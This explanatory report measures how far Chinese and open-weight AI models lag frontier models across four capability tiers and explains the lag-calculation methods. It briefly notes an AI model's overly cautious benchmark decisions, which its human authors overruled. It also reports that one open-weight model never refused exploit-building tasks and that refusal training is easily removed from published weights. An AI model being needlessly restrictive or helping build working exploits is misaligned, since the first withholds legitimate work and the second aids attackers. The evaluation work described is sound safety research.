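# How long lagging AI developers take to match the frontier in chat, long-context reasoning, agentic coding and offensive cyber

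## Leaders, followers and the four capabilities compared

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build the strongest ones, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. When one company has reached a new level of ability, others have usually followed, sometimes within weeks and sometimes after more than a year. The delay depends on which company is following and which ability it is trying to match.

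How freely outsiders can use a model depends on whether its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, has private weights, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's own service. If the weights are published, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it.

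Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models in the same way and scored by the same rule. The frontier on a given date is the best score that any publicly released model has reached by then. The research group Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, so a follower can look closer to the leader than it is. Released models may also have existed for months before they came out. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis.

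The lag is the time between a leader and a follower reaching the same level of capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, which anyone can calculate from past scores. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which has to be forecast. People who quote "the gap" in months nearly always mean the backward-looking lag.

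A short lag can coincide with a large difference in scores. The day after GLM-5.2 came out, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that it scored 51 points on a widely used index, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points.

Parity means that the follower scores no worse than a named leading model on a named test. Without both names, a claim of parity is almost impossible to check. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the same set of tests. GLM-5.2 reached parity on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament for school students, scoring 97.8% to Opus 4.8's 95.7%. It fell short on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where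 it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

### Three races

People arguing about who is catching up with whom tend to conflate three contests: one among the leading closed labs, one between Chinese and American developers, and one between open-weight and closed models.

The closed labs release competing models within weeks of each other. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI or Anthropic has released a new model every 51 days on average since coding agents took off in 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), GPT-5.5 came very close to an early internal version of Mythos Preview that some testers had used. But it was much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks than the April version,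 which Anthropic gave to selected organisations.

The lags between American and Chinese developers have been longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it on Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks until May 2024, fourteen months later. Epoch estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months, on the same index and over nearly the same period. Some of the difference between seven months and three arises because the studies used different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. In Epoch's 2026 update on open-weight models, a stricter rule would raise the average lag from four months to six. But the followers were also different companies. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that the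 open models people talked about used to be almost always the Llama series from Meta, an American company. In the year or so before February 2026, they all came from China.

That shift explains why people now treat the Chinese race and the open-weight race as one. Many Chinese firms publish their weights while most top American models stay closed, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also groups Chinese and open-model companies together as short of computing power, and reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. But the two groups don't fully overlap. OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and a month later Alibaba released Qwen3-Max as a closed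 model. Measurements of "China" and "open" can therefore give different results again whenever a company changes its release policy.

### Four capabilities

Since 2022, the leaders have pulled ahead in four capability tiers in turn: chat, long-context reasoning, agentic coding and offensive cyber. The division is partly a matter of judgement. Cloutier and colleagues identify three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and argue that each needs its own benchmarks because developers soon exhaust the old ones. They don't give offensive cyber its own era, but it is a separate tier here because the leaders' jump in 2026 was so large and because others catching up has different kinds of consequences.

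In the chat tier, a model must answer a self-contained question or request in fluent text. The tests of the time were multiple-choice questions, trivia, school word problems and programming exercises no longer than a single function.

Long-context reasoning combines two abilities that arrived separately. One is taking in a very long input, such as a book or a large body of code. Developers state the limit in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, so a model with a 100,000-token limit can read about 75,000 words at once. The other is working through a hard problem in many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first prominent model trained to do this. Epoch AI found that after o1-preview and a smaller version appeared, the frontier on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. Competition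 mathematics and doctoral-level exam questions became the typical tests of this kind of reasoning. These questions are hard but short, so a model can do well on them and still handle long documents poorly.

In agentic coding, a model does a programmer's job. It receives a real software project and a description of a fault, and it must find the relevant files, edit them, run the program and keep going until the fix works. It does this inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Both scaling01 and Cloutier and colleagues date the take-off of agentic coding to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though scaling01 thinks this break in the trend is more arguable than the one that came with reasoning models. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 partly because they judged that users had a better experience with it and Anthropic's harness than with OpenAI's GPT-5.2,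 which was released less than three weeks later and did better on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks.

Offensive cyber requires a model to find a weakness in a computer system, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the weakness) and, at the hardest level, chain many such steps into a complete attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets.

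| Capability tier | Models that opened it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 |
| | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 |
| Long-context reasoning | Claude with a 100,000-token limit (Anthropic) | May 2023 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a million-token limit (Google) | 15 February 2024 |
| | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 |
| Agentic coding | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 |
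| Offensive cyber | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 |

Mythos Preview is hard to place in this comparison because Anthropic restricted it to chosen partners and it never counted as part of the public frontier. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available nine weeks later. The capability tiers also depend on one another. When a model stalls halfway through a simulated attack, AISI cannot always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the agentic ability to carry out a long plan.

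The tiers should be compared separately, because general benchmark results are often mistaken for evidence about cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to the article, Moonshot showed how quickly a lead can shrink by releasing Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But scaling01 reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model and found none that tested cyber skills, so those scores are not evidence for or against Amodei's estimate.

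### Why the delay matters

The lag limits how long the first developer to reach a capability can offer something nobody else can. This matters commercially because customers will not pay a premium for long if a cheaper model does the same work. For governments, the lag matters strategically. If models keep improving at software engineering at the recent pace, scaling01 argues, whoever controls the best ones will hold a very large advantage for as long as the lag lasts.

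AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A closed developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw a model altogether. These measures depend on controlling access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after publication, but people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. They may not need to, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

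Which lag matters depends on the concern. If a second closed lab reaches Mythos Preview's level, Anthropic loses its lead, but the second lab can still monitor how its model is used and ban accounts. Defenders' preparation time ends only when an open-weight model reaches that level. Defenders also need to know how long open-weight models will take to catch up, which is harder to estimate than how long they took in the past. AISI's mid-2026 estimate of four to seven months describes the past lag, and the institute cautions that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

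### Who measures it

Most of the evidence comes from a few organisations. Epoch AI has the broadest coverage, with a long public record of model scores and studies of individual abilities. AISI has tested cyber skills since 2023, mostly on tasks it created. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models across several fields. It belongs to the US government, so it is hardly neutral in a contest with China, but it is open about its methods. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for people choosing between them, publishes an Intelligence Index that appears in most press coverage. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of the index's weight, and scaling01 interprets it as a measure of everyday usefulness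 rather than general ability.

Independent analysts such as scaling01 and yaroslavvb mostly rework these public scores, but a few run their own tests. *How far behind are open models*, by the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. It concluded that the public tests understate the open-weight lag by almost a factor of two.

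Outside tests do not always confirm the scores that developers publish. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have seen.

Independent evaluators disagree even on which abilities followers match sooner. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with a December 2025 model overall and with a February 2026 model in cyber, which makes the lag shorter in cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, gives a longer lag in cyber, at six to seven months in October compared with four months overall in May. The tests differed, the October study looked at the newer GLM-5.3, and closed models had by then improved sharply in cyber, raising the level followers had to match.

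## How a lag is calculated from benchmark scores

Every estimate of a lag starts from a list of models with their release dates and scores. Analysts make several decisions to convert that list into a number of months, and they make them differently. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, the choice of method alone can change the estimated lag from 5.0 months to 7.6.

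### Points and months

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the frontier forms a staircase that stays flat until a model beats the record, then steps up. The best open-weight models form a second, lower staircase. The score gap is the vertical distance between the two staircases on a given day, and the lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given score.

If F(t) is the frontier's score on date t, and S(t) is the best follower's score on the same date, then:

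score gap = F(t) − S(t)

backward-looking lag = t − T, where T is the date on which the frontier first reached S(t)

forward-looking lag = U − t, where U is the date on which a follower will first reach F(t)

yaroslavvb calculates the backward-looking lag on the day each record-setting open model comes out. For GLM-5.2, t is 16 June 2026 and T is 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. The difference is 103 days, or 3.4 months.

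The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If the leaders gain *a* points per year and the followers gain *b*, a gap of *G* points gives a backward-looking lag of *G/a* years and a forward-looking lag of *G/b* years. For example, a follower with a backward-looking lag of six months that improves at half the leaders' pace will need a year to reach today's frontier.

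### How the ECI turns many tests into one score

No single benchmark can measure lags over several years, because models from 2023 score close to zero on tests hard enough for 2026 models, and recent models all score close to 100% on tests that suited 2023 models. To get around this, Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*.

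The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A student who gets half the answers right on a hard exam may be more capable than one who gets most of them right on an easy exam, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together.

In the ECI, the models are the students and the benchmarks are the exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

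expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with ability along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark is therefore better at separating models of similar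 ability, but it is useful over a narrower range.

Nobody can observe ability, difficulty or slope directly, so a program has to infer all three from the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The program started with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusted the values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

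If a model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores indicate how much harder the new one is. The program can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with a model tested only on the new one.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch reports that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes at a stated success rate. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

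Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single ability is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An ECI lag is therefore a kind of average over abilities, and a follower can be close behind on the index but much further behind in a particular ability, such as hacking.

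ECI scores also have errors, which Epoch estimated in its May and September 2026 analyses using a technique called the bootstrap. Epoch drew a random sample from the full set of benchmark scores, in which some scores appeared several times and others not at all, then refitted the whole statistical model, and repeated this hundreds of times. If an AI model's ECI varies a lot between refits, its score is uncertain. The current version of the index instead uses a Bayesian fit, which directly produces a range of plausible values for each AI model.

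A model's ECI can change without new tests of that model, because Epoch fits all models jointly and new results for one affect the others. Scores for new models change the most. Soon after Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 calculated its ECI as 155.5 from the few results available. By September, Epoch put it at 157.3. The 1.8-point difference equals about a month and a half of progress at the frontier.

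### Four months or six

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is an average of the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days from that date to the day in question. The average was four months.

Epoch tested significance by comparing the open model's score with the older leader's score within each bootstrap refit. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch counted it as having caught up. Comparing scores from the same refit is sensible because an error that shifts both scores together cancels out.

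But the rule favours followers, because an open model can score below the older leader in 95 refits out of 100 and still count as level with it. Less certain scores also make the lag appear shorter, because the weaker model comes out ahead by luck more often. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. This is probably the better single estimate, since the strict rule favours neither side.

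The score gap needs no such rule because it is the average vertical distance between the staircases. Epoch AI found a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Dividing this gap by the rate at which the frontier score rises gives a rough check on the lag. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a straight line Epoch AI fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. At that rate, the frontier rises 8 points in 6.9 months.

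The 5% rule accounts for most of the difference between 6.9 months and four, since the lag is already six months under the strict rule. The remaining 0.9 months is within the margin of error, because a gap of 7 points, the low end of the interval, would correspond to exactly six months.

The check works only if the frontier advanced at a steady pace over the period, and it hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. On Epoch's September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2 was just 3 points below the frontier when it came out in May 2024, but it roughly matched GPT-4, which was nearly 14 months old. Kimi K2.6 had a larger gap of 7.5 points on its release but a shorter lag, since the frontier had been at its level only about half a year before.

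For its earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance between the staircases over the score levels that open models had reached, rather than over days. It again ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring a point less. The average lag was 3.5 months, which the headline gave as three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

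Epoch described the May 2026 lag as slightly larger than this one. But four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the two studies averaged over different things, so they are weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

### Kimi K2.6, step by step

In Epoch's May 2026 table, Kimi K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6 and a release date of 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had raised the frontier to 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 on 18 November 2025. No leading model scored exactly 151.6, so the table gives only a range for the lag. The lag is 153 days (5.0 months) counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to exceed 151.6, or 256 days (8.4 months) counting from GPT-5.

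Interpolation gives a single estimate inside the bracket. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 is 46% of the way from GPT-5's to Gemini 3 Pro's. If the frontier had risen steadily over the 103 days between those two releases, it would have reached 151.6 after 46% of that time, on about 24 September 2025. That gives a lag of 6.8 months.

A bracket is valid only if no other frontier model belongs inside it. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 five days before Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 and never led. GPT-5 Pro did lead, and Epoch's September 2026 table gives it an ECI of 150.3 and a release date of 7 October 2025. By September 2026, Epoch had also revised Kimi K2.6 to 151.0 and Gemini 3 Pro to 153.1. Adding GPT-5 Pro and using the revised scores narrows the bracket to 5.0–6.4 months and lowers the interpolated lag to 6.1 months.

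Kimi K2.6 also shows how much the 5% rule matters. By score alone, its lag at release was about five months, counted from 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro moved the frontier past it. But in May, Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models overlapped, at 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. If Kimi K2.6 came out ahead in just one refit in twenty, it would count as level with Gemini 3 Pro. The lag would then be counted from 10 December, the day before GPT-5.2 came out, and would drop to 4.3 months.

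scaling01 prefers a third approach to brackets and interpolation, which is to fit smooth lines through many releases and measure the horizontal distance between them. The ends of a bracket always over- or underestimate the lag, whereas a fitted line treats both sides alike. Lines also make it possible to see whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

| How the matching date is chosen | Date the frontier reached 151.0 | Lag of Kimi K2.6 at release |
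|---|---|---|
| First model above it (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Interpolation | about 18 October 2025 | 6.1 months |
| Last model below it (GPT-5 Pro) | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Epoch's fitted frontier line | about 31 August 2025 | 7.6 months |

All four rows use Epoch's September 2026 scores. The fitted line gives a longer lag than any point in the bracket because the leaders' releases had fallen below their own trend that autumn. GPT-5 Pro scored two points below the line on the day it came out. Measuring against the line therefore credits the leaders with progress they had not yet made public.

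scaling01 fits a line to the followers as well, so one unusually good or bad release has little effect. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, the bracket was 4.4 to 5.3 months and the distance between the lines was 6.1. scaling01 concedes that this may be unfair to Kimi K3, since a fitted line hides a real break in the trend until several more models have confirmed it.

The calculated lag also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier data and testing how well it predicted later scores. For the ECI, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, although several steadily accelerating curves also did well. A single straight line through the whole period would be too flat for recent years, so it would overstate how many months a given score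 gap represents. scaling01 uses an S-shaped curve for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which cannot go above 100.

Forward-looking lags are also usually based on fitted lines. By extending the Chinese line, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Mythos Preview had no official ECI, so the target of 161 points was itself an estimate. The forecast is longer than the six-month lag that the same method gave looking backward, and quoting one in place of the other would mislead anyone planning for a Mythos-level open model.

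### Why the lag grows between releases

A follower's score stays the same after release, so the backward-looking lag, which is measured from the date the frontier reached that score to the present, grows by a day every day until a better follower appears.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates lag using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale made for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, so its lag was 64 days. On 3 December, 29 days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was unchanged and still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days.

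Unlike the lag, the score gap stays constant between releases and jumps when a new model takes the lead. On 3 December the frontier was at 368, the score of Claude Fable 5.2, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind at 337. A better closed model the next day would have widened the score gap at once but left the lag unchanged, because the frontier would still have reached 337 on the same date.

A follower's lag with a given model is shortest on the day the model is released. Averaging over all days, as Epoch did in May, therefore gives a higher number than averaging over release days, even from identical scores. For example, a developer that releases every four months and is two months behind at each release is four months behind on average. Raschka's figures also depend on which followers are included. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights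 came out on 1 December, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release.

### Separate benchmarks for each era

Cloutier and colleagues use a separate set of benchmarks for each of their three eras, rather than one scale for all years. The early-scaling set consists of GSM8K (school word problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and TriviaQA. The agentic set covers software engineering, web research and banking customer service.

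Each model's result on a benchmark is converted to a percentage of the era's best result. A model's composite score is the plain average of these percentages. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. The lag is the time from a closed model's release until an open model gets a higher composite score. Across the three eras, the time needed to match each era's first closed model halved from one era to the next, according to the study.

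This keeps the tests relevant to what people were using models for, and it avoids the ECI's assumption that one ability explains all the scores. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves and served the open models with the software and hardware in use when those models came out. But they chose the benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity", and they don't give informative tests more weight than uninformative ones.

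The scale also changes when a new model sets a much higher record on a benchmark. Every older model's percentage on that benchmark shrinks, and so do the differences between them. The benchmark then counts for less in any comparison of the older models, which could in principle reverse their order and change a lag that was already calculated. Composite scores from different eras cannot be compared either, because 12 points on one set of tests may represent more or less ability than 36 on another.

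Each era gives only a few lags, so the result depends heavily on which closed model is chosen. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, close to the 5.0-month lower end of its ECI bracket. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher.

### Which date counts

A model's date can be the day its developer finishes training it, lets employees use it, releases it to customers or, in the case of an open-weight model, publishes the weights. Nearly all the studies use release dates because these are public.

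The choice of start date could change a follower's lag behind Mythos Preview's level of ability by almost three and a half months. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of the model from 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and the related Claude Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June. scaling01 used the April date, partly because the February version may not have been the finished model.

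A lagging developer's model can also have more than one release date. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026, but it had not released the weights four days later, when *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported on the open-weight lag. The AI Security Institute was waiting for the weights before testing the model. Raschka uses the date the weights come out, which is the right choice for anyone worried about misuse. The launch date matters more to a customer who only wants a cheaper service.

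A common objection to using release dates is that American labs spend longer on safety testing, so their models are older than they look. The effect is easy to write down:

lag between ends of training = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

Release dates give the right lag if both sides wait equally long between finishing training and releasing a model. scaling01 guesses that the American labs' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the lag.

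Cloutier and colleagues reply that long waits between training and release are not new. GPT-4 came out 218 days after it finished training, and even if Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February, only 114 days passed before Fable 5 came out. This is a good answer to the claim that safety testing explains why lags have become shorter. If the followers' waits stayed about the same, correcting for the leaders' waits would lengthen the old lag by more than the recent one, and the decline would look steeper. But it doesn't show that the recent lags are accurate. If the followers released their models straight after training, a leader's wait of 114 days could still make the measured lag more than three months too short.

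### Levels that nobody has matched yet

An average lag usually covers only the levels that followers have reached. This makes followers look faster than they are, because the levels that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing. Suppose a leader passes three levels on the same day. A follower matches one after three months and another after six, and still hasn't matched the third after a year. The average of the two finished lags is 4.5 months, but the third lag is already twelve months long, so the average of all three must be at least seven months.

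Epoch's October 2025 estimate is open to this problem because it measured the lag only at levels both staircases had reached. The best open-weight model then scored, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, had an ECI of 139.6, while GPT-5 had 150. The average excluded most of the levels in between, however long open models would eventually take to reach them. Epoch also pointed to an error in the other direction. Newer open models such as gpt-oss-120b had too few benchmark results for an ECI, so the gap on that date probably looked larger than it was.

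*How far behind are open models* sets thresholds on every benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months.

The study assigns that lag to January 2025, when the follower caught up. Assigning it to September 2024 would distort the most recent part of the record. Of the thresholds that closed models crossed in the past few months, only those that open models matched quickly would have a lag, so the gap would always seem to be closing. By using the follower's date, the study measures how old the gaps were that open models closed in a given month, which works as fairly for the present as for the past. Epoch's day-by-day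 method avoids the problem in a similar way, since on every day there is a best open model to trace back to the frontier.

Scores vary by chance, so the first model to cross a threshold is often one that got lucky. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of an early lucky crossing and makes the lag look longer than it is. An untested model that would have crossed first can also make the lag look longer. The study rejected thresholds where either problem seemed likely to change the result much. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those decisions, and the study's human authors overruled some that they found too cautious.

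## Chatbots, 2022 to 2024: more than a year to match GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, running on GPT-3.5, and released the much stronger GPT-4 three and a half months later. Rival closed labs took about a year to match GPT-4, while Chinese and open-weight developers took about fourteen months. That fourteen-month gap is still the longest between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has recorded.

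### Catching up with GPT-3.5

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023. Cloutier and colleagues call it the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, but its composite score was only 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version that OpenAI sold to developers. The gap to the frontier was even wider, because the stronger GPT-4 had already been out for four months.

In December 2023 the French company Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B and reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. If so, the lag was about a year. Cloutier and colleagues instead date the catch-up to July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86. That was almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release and 17 months after OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023.

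But 86 is so far above 75.7 that a weaker open model had probably passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3 70B passed it in April 2024, scoring 119.3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 116.6, but Llama's score is very uncertain, with a range of 88 to 125. The lag behind GPT-3.5 could therefore be from 12 to 20 months, depending on the test.

### Catching up with GPT-4

GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has led for even a third as long. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, ten days before GPT-4's first anniversary. In yaroslavvb's data, it is the first closed model to reach a higher level than GPT-4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so at least one rival lab had passed GPT-4 by then.

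In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to match GPT-4, by Epoch AI's standard that two models are equal if their scores are within one ECI point. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so open-weight models matched GPT-4 no later than Chinese models did.

By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, about a sixth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, came close to GPT-4o that autumn. DeepSeek V3 followed in December with a composite score of 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Cloutier and colleagues count this slightly lower score as a match, which makes the lag a little over seven months.

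yaroslavvb gets a longer lag for the same model. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 was only level with Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months old. This is the widest gap in yaroslavvb's data, but the current version of the index relies on hard recent tests, and models from 2023 all score near the bottom. It even ranks a small model called Solar Mini above Mixtral and Llama 2 70B, so yaroslavvb left Solar Mini out. The order of the early chatbots on this index is too noisy to contradict Epoch's fourteen months.

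| Level to match | Follower | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | Llama 3 70B | ECI | 17 months |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | SemiAnalysis composite | 20 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | First rival closed lab | ECI | about 12 months |
| | First Chinese model | ECI | 14 months |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | DeepSeek V3 | Artificial Analysis index | 9.8 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (1.4 points short) | SemiAnalysis composite | 7 months |

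### From anonymous votes to Elo ratings

The best-known measure of chat ability comes from public votes on Arena, a website that opened as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

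A simple percentage of wins would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and chooses the strengths that best explain all the votes together. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B, then:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Arena presents the strengths on the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use. In terms of the ratings R, the same formula is:

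chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of votes, excluding ties. Arena originally calculated true Elo ratings, which change after each contest, but switched to the Bradley-Terry method because it gives better estimates. People still call the results Elo scores.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Arena ratings to track how open-weight models and Chinese models compare with the frontier. The last column below applies the formula to the report's figures.

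| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B (best open-weight model) | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | o1 (1,405) | DeepSeek R1 (1,400; best Chinese model) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | GLM-5 (1,454; best open-weight model) | 49 | 57% |
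| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464; best Chinese model) | 39 | 56% |

### What a 39-point lead means

Stanford HAI describes the last of these gaps as 2.7% and concludes that the difference between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The percentage is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means almost nothing because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, like the ECI's. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would make the same gap 8.4% without changing any predicted votes.

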